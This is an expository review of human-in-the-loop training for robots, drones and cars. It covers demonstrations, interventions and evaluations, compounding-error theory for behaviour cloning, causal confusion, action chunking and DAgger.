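# Human-in-the-loop training of deep-learning autonomous systems: methods, variable human input, distribution shift and cost

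## How a person can take part in training an autonomous system

In human-in-the-loop training, people take part while a machine learns to act by itself. The machine may be a robot arm, a drone, a car or a program that operates a computer. A neural network chooses the machine's actions, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the choices are good. People can perform the task for the network to copy, take over the controls when the machine goes wrong, or watch and judge the result. Large systems now use all three. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso from recorded human performances, human corrections and labels of success or failure.

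### A drone that learns to land

Landing a drone is a convenient example because the problem can be described with a few numbers. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) gave a simulated four-rotor drone the task of landing on a small platform on top of a ground vehicle. A camera under the drone takes pictures of 320 by 240 pixels, and a hand-written vision program finds the landing pad in each picture and measures its position and apparent size. These measurements, together with the drone's own position, orientation and speeds, make up an observation of 15 numbers. The action is the four numbers that a pilot sends with a joystick: roll, pitch, yaw and throttle. The policy, which is the function that turns the observation into the action, is a small neural network that computes a new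 action 10.5 times a second.

The state is the true situation, including anything the sensors don't report, such as a gust of wind about to arrive. Roboticists commonly treat observation and state as the same thing. Amin and colleagues do so too, though they acknowledge in a footnote that this is not true in general.

A rollout, or episode, is one run of the policy in its environment. The drone starts above the platform at a random horizontal position, and the rollout ends when it touches down or after 500 steps, about 48 seconds. Goecks and colleagues count a landing within half a metre of the platform's centre as a success. Some methods also need a reward, a number that the policy is trained to maximise. For landing, the simplest reward would be 1 for a success and 0 for anything else.

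What makes this harder than sorting photographs is that each action changes what the camera records next. Suppose the drone drifts too far to the left. The pad then sits further to the right in the next picture, and the policy must choose its next action from a picture that a better policy would never have met. A program that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, call physical interaction a closed-loop process for this reason. Amin and colleagues write the probability of a whole rollout as a product, in which o stands for an observation, a for an action and π for the policy:

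p(o₀) · π(a₀|o₀) · p(o₁|o₀, a₀) · π(a₁|o₁) · p(o₂|o₁, a₁) · …

Training can change only the π factors, which describe the policy, and not the p factors, which describe the world. But every p factor after the first depends on the preceding action, so changing the policy also changes which observations the system receives. This leads to policy-induced shift, in which the policy's own errors take it into states that its human teacher never visited.

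### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

In supervised learning, somebody supplies the action that should follow each recorded observation, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between its action and the recorded one. Goecks and colleagues measure this difference by the mean squared error, the average of ‖π(sₜ) − aₜ‖² over all the records, where sₜ is the observation at step t, π(sₜ) is the network's action and aₜ is the person's. When the recorded actions are a person's own, as here, the method is called behaviour cloning. It is quick and fairly stable, since the data do not change during training. But the error measures only how closely the network's commands match the pilot's, so it can be large for a command that lands the drone just as well and tiny for one that tips it over the platform's edge.

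In reinforcement learning, the learner (the policy in training, together with the machine it controls) does not need to be shown the right actions. It tries actions, collects rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought more. In landing, the reward comes only at the end, after as many as 500 actions, most of which had little effect on the outcome. A value function helps to work out which actions deserve credit. It estimates the total future reward from a given state, which for the landing reward above is the chance of a successful landing. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average from that state. In its simplest form it is A(o, a) = r + V(o′) − V(o), averaged over what may happen next, where r is the immediate reward, V the value function and o′ the next observation. If the policy lands the drone six times out of ten from its present position,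 V is 0.6. If a roll to the right then brings the drone to a position where V is 0.8, the roll has an advantage of +0.2, even though no reward has come in yet, and training makes that roll more likely.

Many algorithms also store each step in a replay buffer, as a record of observation, action, reward and next observation, and train on the same records many times. Off-policy algorithms can do this regardless of who or what chose the action, so people can supply some of the records. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) fills one buffer from three sources: a large pretrained robot policy, the small network that reinforcement learning is improving, and people who take over by teleoperation, steering the robot remotely through a device that records their commands as the robot's actions.

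In principle, a drone could learn to land from the reward alone. But an untrained policy issues more or less random commands, which will hardly ever bring the drone down within half a metre of a chosen point. Its rewards are then all zero, and no action looks better than any other. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) reports that the leading methods of the time needed thousands or millions of samples. A million steps at 10.5 a second takes more than 26 hours of flight, not counting battery changes and rotor replacements. Learning by trial and error can also badly damage the vehicle. In an early experiment, *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) built a drone solely to fly into things and crashed it 11,500 times to gather examples of what to avoid, which would be impractical with a car.

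*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares training with and without human help on three tasks: pressing a memory card into its slot, fitting a car dashboard with two arms, and flipping an object in a pan. Reinforcement learning from scratch, with neither demonstrations nor corrections, succeeded 0% of the time on all three. The full system, with human help, succeeded 100% of the time after one to two hours of training per task. We can't tell from these results what months of practice from scratch might achieve, but Xu and colleagues point out that on a real robot every episode takes time and every failure adds wear.

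If a good enough simulator exists, the crashes that occur during training can happen in simulation. Angelis, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Agile Landing on Turbulent Waters*, trained a landing policy by reinforcement learning in simulation and then landed a real drone on a platform floating in a pool with waves made by hand. A human teacher is therefore no longer strictly necessary for drone landing, but the task remains a good example because its records are small enough to write out in full.

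### Three kinds of human input

Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, sort human input by how much control the person has. In a demonstration, the person has full control and performs the whole task. In an intervention, the person and the learner share control. The learner acts while the person watches, and the person takes over when failure looks close or blocks a single action and substitutes another. In an evaluation, the learner has control throughout, and the person only judges what it did, using a score, a success label or a comparison of two rollouts.

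Demonstrations, interventions and evaluations produce different records for the drone. Goecks and colleagues collected demonstrations and interventions; the last line of the table shows what evaluations would look like.

| Input | Who flies | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person, for the whole flight | Up to 500 rows, each with the 15 observed numbers and the person's 4 commands |
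| Intervention | The learner, except while the person holds down a trigger on the joystick | Rows of the same form, but only from the takeover: about 31 of them for three seconds |
| Evaluation | The learner, for the whole flight | The learner's own observations and commands, plus the judgement: "success" for the flight, a plus or minus at one moment, or "flight A was better than flight B" |

A demonstration does not record how well the pilot acted, and behaviour cloning treats every action in it as correct. An intervention has the same format, and Goecks and colleagues add it to the same dataset, but it begins in a state where the learner had got into trouble, which a good pilot's demonstrations may never reach. The moment of takeover is also informative, because until then the person was content to let the learner continue. Storing only the person's part of the run loses this information.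 The 2024 manipulation system retains more of it by storing the person's corrections in both its demonstration buffer and its reinforcement-learning buffer, and the learner's own steps only in the latter. An evaluation contains no human action to clone. A single success label can cover as many as 500 commands, and the training method must determine which of them contributed to the success.

Methods that give a person more control over training generally require more effort and skill. Goecks argues that demonstrating a task is the most demanding method and fails altogether when the person cannot do the task. Someone who could never steer a many-jointed arm through a cramped space can still tell whether it got there. Judging the outcome takes less effort and skill, but the system learns more slowly because it has to find good behaviour mostly by its own exploration instead of seeing it done.

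Waytowich and colleagues also meant their ordering as a schedule for training, which starts with demonstrations, moves on to interventions and then evaluations, and ends with reinforcement learning alone. They suggest moving on when performance reaches a set level, when one kind of input runs out, or when the learner's actions have a higher advantage than the person's. Seven years later, Physical Intelligence's own announcement of *π*0.6* (2025) describes learning to assemble boxes in nearly the same order, with instruction first, then coaching, then practice. In actual training, the stages overlap. Amin and colleagues begin with demonstrations, but then collect success labels and corrections during the same rollouts.

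*Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, instead divides the field by what the learner asks and which answers the person may give. It uses four categories: showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating. A success label for a whole flight is "categorizing", a comparison of flights is "sorting", and "evaluating" covers step-by-step feedback, including the physical corrections that Waytowich and colleagues class as interventions. This scheme is better for judging how much information an answer holds. For machines that can break things, dividing methods by who has control seems more useful, because whoever has the controls determines which states the machine enters and whether anyone can stop it.

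### Training, supervising and labelling

The phrase "human in the loop" has several meanings. In writing on autonomous weapons, it usually refers to a person who must initiate each of the weapon's actions, and has nothing to do with learning. Within machine learning, *Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Safe and Ethical Autonomous Vehicles* (Emami, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) uses it for human input to reinforcement learning, the labelling of sensor data, and drivers' supervision of a car's autopilot.

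Labelling a fixed dataset is easier to distinguish from training in the loop than recording demonstrations is. If annotators draw boxes around the landing pad in ten thousand stored pictures, their work changes the network, but the network's behaviour has no effect on which picture comes next. In the loop that Cui and colleagues describe, the learner's behaviour affects the teacher's response, which affects the training data, which affects the learner's later behaviour. Read strictly, this description also excludes demonstrations that a pilot records before training begins. They become part of a loop once the pilot sees where the policy fails and records more, and most methods that do have a loop start from such a batch.

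Supervising a finished system is not in itself training, because it does not update the system's parameters. Gao and colleagues distinguish execution, in which new observations can change the next action but the parameters stay fixed, from training, which updates the parameters for later decisions. For example, an operator who takes the controls of a finished drone in a high wind saves the drone, but the policy will do the same thing in the next high wind unless someone trains it on the record of the intervention.

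A safety driver seems to fall on both sides of this line. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked with a driving model of about 140 million parameters on production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where drivers or safety testers had to take over when necessary. At each takeover the car saved a 60-second segment of driving, half from before the takeover and half from after. At the time, the takeovers were only supervision, because they did not change the model. They became interventions in the full sense when the researchers later trained on 11,162 of these segments, though the drivers had done nothing differently. A person therefore takes part in training if their input eventually changes the parameters, whatever their job or intentions. By the two-way standard of Cui and colleagues, the loop closes only when the retrained model goes back on the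 road and draws new takeovers, but Ren and colleagues tested theirs in scenes reconstructed from real driving.

However, the driver's intentions affect the data. A safety driver takes over to avoid a collision rather than to teach the model, and may do so late or when the car is driving well. Training the model to imitate the unmodified logs raised its success rate in the reconstructed scenes from 70.87% to 75.30%. When Ren and colleagues instead shifted the corrections to earlier moments and used a separately trained scorer to choose between these and other possible paths, the rate reached 81.60%.

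Four difficulties recur wherever people train machines in these ways. First, people are inconsistent, so *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, treats human takeovers as mixed in quality from the start. Second, deployment differs from training, because the policy's own errors lead it into unfamiliar states and because it encounters new objects, places, lighting and hardware. Third, human time is expensive, and constant vigilance wears supervisors out, which limits how long and how widely they can train robots (Liu, 2026, *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*). Fourth, people judge badly in situations they did not foresee, where a wrong judgement may do the most harm.

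## Learning from demonstrations, and why small errors grow

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. Over N recorded pairs of a state sᵢ and an action aᵢ, it looks for the policy with the smallest average loss ℓ:

π̂ = arg min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

For continuous commands, such as the drone pilot's, the loss is usually the squared error. When the demonstrator picks from a short list, such as the buttons of a game controller, the simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Networks that output a probability for each action commonly train with the log loss, −log π(aᵢ|sᵢ), which is small when the network gives the demonstrator's action a high probability. Much of the disagreement over how well cloning works arises because different theorems use different losses.

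Whatever the loss, the average runs only over states that the demonstrator visited, and a good demonstrator rarely visits bad ones.

### Learning to steer

This difficulty was already clear in the 1980s. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained a small network to steer a converted Chevrolet van using a camera and a laser range finder. The training set was 1,200 computer-generated road scenes, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second. This was not strictly behaviour cloning, because nobody demonstrated the driving. Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a human driver next, and warned that it would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

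The later version, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, did learn from a person. Someone drove the van at about four miles an hour for five minutes while the network learned to match the driver's steering direction from the live camera picture, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels. To add the mistakes missing from the person's driving, software shifted and rotated each picture to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres off to one side or turned by up to six degrees. For each altered picture, a simple steering model calculated the direction that would take the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. After this training the network could drive at 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile.

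A long straight stretch caused a different problem, because the network forgot what it had learned about curves. Pomerleau therefore kept a buffer of 200 pictures and replaced 15 of them at a time. Pomerleau's companion paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a version in which ten of the 15 discarded pictures were those the network already handled best and five were chosen at random. Some were discarded at random because drivers occasionally steer the wrong way for a moment. The network never learns to fit the pictures recorded at those moments, so they would have piled up if only well-learned pictures had been discarded.

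Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), at the chip company NVIDIA, returned to the idea with a much larger network and far more driving. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, they collected about 72 hours of data and trained a 250,000-parameter network to minimise the squared error in steering. Three cameras behind the windscreen recorded the road at once, so the left and right cameras showed what the middle one would have seen if the car were off-centre. Software simulated the shifts in between, as well as rotations, and labelled each altered image with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

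Shifted images work for lane-keeping because simple geometry gives both the new picture and the right steering correction. Bojarski and colleagues still had to assume that everything below the horizon was flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees. No comparable formula gives the picture or the right next movement for a robot hand that has half-dropped a cup.

### From a small error rate to a large cost

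Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that policy-induced shift can make the total loss from cloning errors grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, and each step gets a penalty from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In the states that a deterministic demonstrator visits, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's with an average probability of ε over the T steps.

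1. Start the demonstrator and the policy in the same state, with the same luck. Until the policy first picks a different action, both pass through the same states and pay the same costs.
2. Let εₜ be the chance that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator in the state that the demonstrator reaches at step t. The chance that the *first* disagreement comes at step t is at most εₜ.
3. After that disagreement the policy may be somewhere its training data never covered, so nothing guarantees good behaviour. At worst it pays 1 at every remaining step, which is at most T in all.
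4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T·ε₁ + T·ε₂ + … + T·ε_T. The error rates add up to εT, so the total is at most εT².

If the T steps were T unrelated photographs to label, the expected number of mistakes would be only εT. The extra factor of T comes from step 3, where one mistake leads to mistakes at every later step.

Suppose a policy runs for T = 100 steps, with an independent chance ε = 0.01 of a mistake at each step. If it never recovers from its first mistake, the chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which rises from 1% at the first step to 63% at the last. Adding these chances over all the steps gives 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 37 expected steps off course. If the policy corrects each mistake immediately, the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The error rate on the demonstrations is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from that rate alone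 which kind of policy we have.

The bound itself gives 100 here, which is no information at all, since a task of 100 steps cannot cost more. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate:

| ε | T | Expected steps off course, no recovery | Expected steps off course, instant recovery | εT² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |

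Between the last two rows the task doubles in length. The cost nearly quadruples without recovery, but only doubles with it.

### The dispute over how fast errors grow

Practitioners have often found that plain cloning works well, which seems inconsistent with a quadratic penalty. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, explain the discrepancy by sorting tasks into three regimes of covariate shift, a change in the inputs a model receives. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so any remaining error comes from the limits of the network or its sensors.

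In the easy regime, the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, so enough data drives ε to zero and leaves no errors to compound. In the hard regime, the network cannot represent that policy, perhaps because its camera misses something the person could see, and its errors also lead to states that the demonstrator never visits. A total error on the order of εT² is then unavoidable in the worst case, unless the learner can ask the demonstrator for more help, as in the interactive method DAgger.

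Spencer and colleagues call the middle case the "Goldilocks" regime. The network still makes errors, but the demonstrator visits every state that the policy will reach, if only rarely. No state is more than C times as common in the policy's rollouts as in the demonstrations. The extra cost of cloning is then at most CuεT or εT², whichever is smaller, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. With ε = 0.01, T = 100, u = 1 and C = 10, the bound falls from 100 to 10. If C is 100 or more, the bound stays at 100. They propose a family of methods that use a simulator to find which states the policy reaches and correct for the difference from the demonstrations, which reduces the extra cost to the order of εT without querying the demonstrator again.

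They also found that cloning solved the standard benchmarks of the time very well. Those benchmarks are therefore in the easy regime and provide poor evidence about how errors grow. They think many real tasks fall in the middle regime, but acknowledge that this is speculation.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) accept that the last step of the quadratic bound is tight, since Ross and Bagnell gave a three-state task that attains it. But they count errors per rollout instead of per step. Let ρ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator at least once in a rollout. If R is the largest total reward a rollout can earn, the policy falls short of a deterministic demonstrator by at most R × ρ. The demonstrator's rollouts and the policy's own are identical up to the first disagreement, so ρ is the same measured on either, and moving from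 training to deployment adds no penalty.

Minimising the log loss fits the probability of whole rollouts, which lets Foster and colleagues bound ρ directly. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ

shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

and T does not appear. To put numbers in, take a reward of 1 for success, a thousand candidate policies and 95% confidence. The right-hand side is then about 85/n, so a thousand demonstrations keep the success rate within 8.5 percentage points of the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. (A real network has vastly more than a thousand possible settings, and the theory handles such classes with other measures of size.)

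The theorem holds under four conditions. One of the candidate policies must match the demonstrator exactly. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural policies do; with separate parameters for each step, the bound regains a factor of T. The total reward must stay fixed as the task gets longer. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly. The demonstrator must be deterministic. When the demonstrator's choices are partly random, as a person's are, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, and with rewards at every step the number of demonstrations needed can grow as T² even with log loss.

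The quadratic bound still holds. Both arguments multiply ρ by the largest shortfall a spoiled rollout can cause. Ross and Bagnell obtain ρ by adding up T per-step error rates, which gives at most εT, whereas Foster and colleagues obtain it from the number of demonstrations. A policy that errs independently on 1% of steps still spoils 63% of its 100-step rollouts, but the newer theorem shows that, under its conditions, training on enough demonstrations will not produce such a policy. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

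Both proofs count any mismatch as a full error. That is reasonable for button presses, but steering commands are real numbers, and a learned command almost never matches the demonstrated one exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner gets within 1/n of the right function while its expected 0–1 loss stays at 1. With ε = 1, the quadratic bound becomes T², which is uninformative because it holds for any policy.

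Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measure errors by distance, and get a much worse result under assumptions that sound mild. The demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and the machine is stable, so the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody is. The learner is given only demonstrations, with no information about how the machine responds to commands. Its policy changes smoothly with the state, depends only on the current state, and adds no randomness except noise of a fixed kind. They construct a family of tasks that includes, for any such learner, at least one on which its error is of order 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. That factor is about 130 at T = 100 and about 17,000 at T = 200.

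A one-dimensional example, simplified from theirs, shows how this can happen. Let x be the machine's deviation from its proper path, and suppose that at each step it becomes either 1.05x + u or −1.05x + u, where u is the policy's command. The demonstrator never deviates, so the recordings don't reveal which sign is right. Near x = 0, any smooth policy behaves roughly like u = kx for some number k. To shrink the deviation in the first machine, k must lie between −2.05 and −0.05. In the second it must lie between 0.05 and 2.05. No value does both, so whichever k the learner settles on, one of the two machines will amplify its errors. (This toy machine would drift even if left alone. The full proof uses a pair of two-dimensional machines that would settle down by themselves, and shows that copying the demonstrator in the directions the recordings do cover forces the policy to destabilise one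 of them.)

In simulations of the construction, learned policies performed worse in rollouts as training went on, even though their loss on held-out demonstrations fell. Random commands did better than every learned policy, because the machine recovers by itself unless something systematically pushes it off course. If the machine is not stable by itself and its state has enough dimensions, error growth can reach 2ᵀ, and no method that learns from demonstrations alone can prevent this in the worst case.

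The four results use different measures of error and make different assumptions:

| Result | What counts as an error | Main assumptions | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound (2010) | Any mismatch, at rate ε per step | None about recovery | At most εT² |
| Three regimes (2021) | Any mismatch, at rate ε per step | Unlimited data | None if the network can represent the demonstrator; at most CuεT if the demonstrations cover the policy's states; up to εT² otherwise |
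| Log-loss bound (2024) | Any mismatch within a whole rollout | Deterministic demonstrator among the candidates, shared parameters | At most of order R/n, whatever T is |
| Exponential bound (2025) | Distance from the demonstrator's command | Continuous actions, unknown machine, simple policy | In the worst case, at least of order 1.05ᵀ times the training error, up to a ceiling |

These results do not contradict one another. An error that starts as a tiny distance can grow exponentially and still stay within the quadratic bound, because that bound measures error by mismatches, and by that measure the error was never small. The log-loss theorem requires a policy that can learn to match the demonstrator exactly, which is impossible with finite data when the demonstrator is deterministic and its commands are continuous. In the easy regime the training error is exactly zero, so it remains zero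 when multiplied by 1.05ᵀ. The simulated walker has continuous actions, but it is not a counterexample to the exponential bound, which applies to the worst task in a family rather than to every task.

The 2025 setting fits robots, drones and cars best, because their commands are continuous and nobody knows their dynamics perfectly. But a worst-case result doesn't establish how common bad cases are. The proof also suggests two possible ways to avoid the worst case, using either demonstrations that spread over more states or policies that are not simple in the sense above.

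### Causal confusion

All these bounds assume a given error rate and don't account for which steps the errors fall on. For example, if a driver brakes once in a 100-step recording, the pedal changes twice, once when it is pressed and once when it is released. A policy that repeats the previous action is right on 98 of the 100 steps, but it will never begin to brake.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use the name causal confusion for failures in which a cloned policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of what caused it. In their illustration, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, and this predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network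 has no reason to start. An identical network with the dashboard masked has to look at the road, and drives better with less information.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, they printed it as a small number in a corner of the screen. Policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or never matched them, although in Pong their loss on held-out demonstrations was lower. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance against 269 and having 6.5 collisions against 3.4.

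Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that reflects the true causes. The learner can try different subsets in the environment and compare the rewards, or ask the demonstrator about states where the subsets lead to different actions. Both methods require information beyond the original recordings.

Spencer and colleagues dispute this diagnosis. They argue that the network in these experiments observes every relevant variable, so there is no hidden cause, and cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data covering all situations. They attribute the failure to ordinary covariate shift, made worse by feedback: the network relies on an input that predicts the action well in the recordings, but that input changes once the network's own actions determine it. They acknowledge that a cause the network cannot observe would be a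 problem even with unlimited data.

I don't think the name matters much, but the condition about covering all situations matters a great deal. Ordinary driving never includes a brake light that is on while nobody is braking, so more data from ordinary driving will not separate the light from the reason for braking. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) makes a similar point about a network that can reproduce part of its target exactly by copying one of its inputs. This shortcut solves the imitation problem exactly, and no amount of data removes it.

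Milder versions of this problem had already appeared in ALVINN. One network learned to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. When Pomerleau sent the van back the other way, it swerved from side to side because the network had been steering mostly by the ditch. The 1989 network also received as input whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and had to output the same judgement for the current one. The answer rarely changes between images, so Pomerleau set this input to random values early in training to stop the network from just copying it.

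Later remedies tend to target a particular cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that see past observations and learn to repeat the previous action. Because the misleading cue is known in advance, the method can train from recordings alone. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to steer the network's attention towards what mattered to them, so people contribute their gaze as well as their actions to a demonstration.

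### What predicting sequences of actions does and doesn't fix

The most widespread change to cloning since these problems became clear is action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, called a chunk, from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the policy receives a new observation. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), Action Chunking with Transformers and Diffusion Policy made this popular in robot manipulation. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), the large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions, increasingly work this way too. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) reports that, in its tests, methods for making one-action-at-a-time policies more robust did substantially worse than policies that predict sequences.

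In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) use the exponential bound to offer an explanation of why a robot can do better by looking less often. If the machine is stable when left alone, small errors die away while a chunk plays out, because the policy isn't reacting to them and making them worse. They prove that, with chunks above a certain modest length, the error over a rollout stays within a constant factor of the training error, however long the task. The earlier theorem still holds, because it covers only simple policies, and a chunked policy isn't simple, since it acts on an old observation. The robot has to *execute* the chunk to get this protection, so predicting ten actions and using only the first doesn't provide it.

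Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet", because it relies on that stability. Many robot arms plausibly have it, since the policy only sets a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. For machines without it, they recommend adding a small random push to each of the demonstrator's commands before it reaches the motors, while recording the intended command. The demonstrator, whether a person or a program, then has to correct for the pushes, and the recording includes those corrections. ALVINN's shifted pictures served the same purpose in software, but they required a formula for the right correction. Some demonstrations should be recorded without these pushes, because a policy trained only on disturbed ones can inherit a drift that more data won't remove.

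The stability explanation seems incomplete. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small errors into the actions of policies on twelve manipulation tasks and tracked whether the errors grew or shrank. Few states were clearly stable. In states where the trend could be determined, errors often grew, and giving the policy a new observation after the error seldom turned growth into clear recovery. Chunking evidently helps on tasks that meet the theorem's main condition only in some states or not at all.

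*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proposes that chunking helps mainly because the policy acts on older observations. Early in a rollout the policy has made fewer errors, so its observations are closer to its training data. If it can predict the demonstrator's later actions from an older observation, it may do better than by reacting to a current one that its own errors have moved further from that data. Another explanation is that people's actions depend on what they just did as well as on what they see, and a chunk captures some of that dependence. These explanations can all be partly true, and how much each contributes may well differ between tasks.

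Chunking also causes problems. The robot cannot react to a surprise in the middle of a chunk. Consecutive chunks may not match where they meet, and *ChunkFlow* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting jitter lowers the success rate of VLAs. Within a chunk, *When to Switch* (2026) finds that prediction error is about 1.3 times as high where the motion changes character as at comparable points elsewhere. The errors in the braking example also occurred at such changes. In manipulation, these are often the moments when a gripper must close or let go.

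A longer sequence of actions also doesn't teach a policy which cues to use. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* lists current examples: general-purpose robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and vision-language-action models (VLAs) whose behaviour hardly changes when the wording of the instruction does. One explanation is that the images carry so much more data than the sentence that the sentence has little effect. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of the fixes works for another case. The only general remedy the paper names is to ask the demonstrator what to do while the policy is running, which is expensive.

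## Correcting the policy in the states it reaches

One remedy for policy-induced shift is to let the policy make mistakes and have a person show what to do next. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010).

### DAgger and its guarantee

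DAgger alternates between running the policy and retraining it. The "expert" is whoever supplies the correct actions, either a person or a program.

1. Record some demonstrations and train a first policy on them by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the current policy and save the states it visits.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. Add the labelled states to the dataset, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
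5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, compare all the policies and keep the best.

Suppose the policy lets the drone drift to the left of the landing pad. Under DAgger, the pilot labels every moment of the drift with the command that would bring the drone back, and the next policy trains on those labels.

The algorithm can also mix control by executing the expert's action with probability β at each step and the policy's action otherwise, with β shrinking from round to round. This keeps the expert from wasting time on states that early, poor policies reach but a better policy never will. But Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, with the expert in control only in the first round, often works best.

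The guarantee is that the policy's extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. Here ε is the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert in the states that *the policy* visits, and u is again the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on.

This follows from comparing a series of rollouts. The expert controls the whole of the first one. In the second, the policy takes the first step and the expert takes the rest. In the third, the policy takes the first two steps, and so on until it takes all T. Consecutive rollouts differ only in who controls one step, and the expert controls every step after it in both. The cost rises by at most u if the policy disagrees with the expert at that step, and otherwise stays the same. The chance of disagreement averages ε over the T steps, so the cost rises by at most uTε from the first rollout to the last.

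For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, Tε is 1, which means one wrong action per rollout on average, and DAgger's bound equals u. The bound is 1 if the expert can always undo a mistake with a penalty of 1, and 5 if the penalty is 5. The cloning bound, εT², is 100 in both cases. If a mistake is final, as when a drone hits a tree on its first step, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than cloning's.

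The comparison between 1 and 100 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε is measured on different flights in the two bounds. A 1% error rate is probably easier to reach on a good pilot's clean flights than on DAgger's collection of partly failed ones.

Ross and colleagues use online learning theory to show that DAgger will find a policy with a low ε. In each round, the learner commits to a policy, which is then scored on the data the rollouts produce. Retraining on all the data collected so far is a "no-regret" strategy, meaning that over many rounds the average score approaches that of the single policy that would have been best on all the data in hindsight. The best policy in the sequence must do at least as well as the average. So if some policy can match the expert's labels across all the data, DAgger will produce one that does about as well on the states it reaches itself.

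This argument requires an expert who can label any state the learner reaches and a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex, so for deep policies the theorem is a reason to expect good results but not a guarantee. Even with unlimited rollouts in each round, the required number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. For u = 1 and T = 100, that is on the order of a hundred rounds, more than most people would be willing to complete.

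### Labelling without control

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. A planning program can compute an action for any state it receives, but a human driver turns the wheel a little, sees how the car responds and adjusts. In the simplest form of DAgger, only the policy's commands reach the car, so the driver never finds out whether a correction was too weak or too strong.

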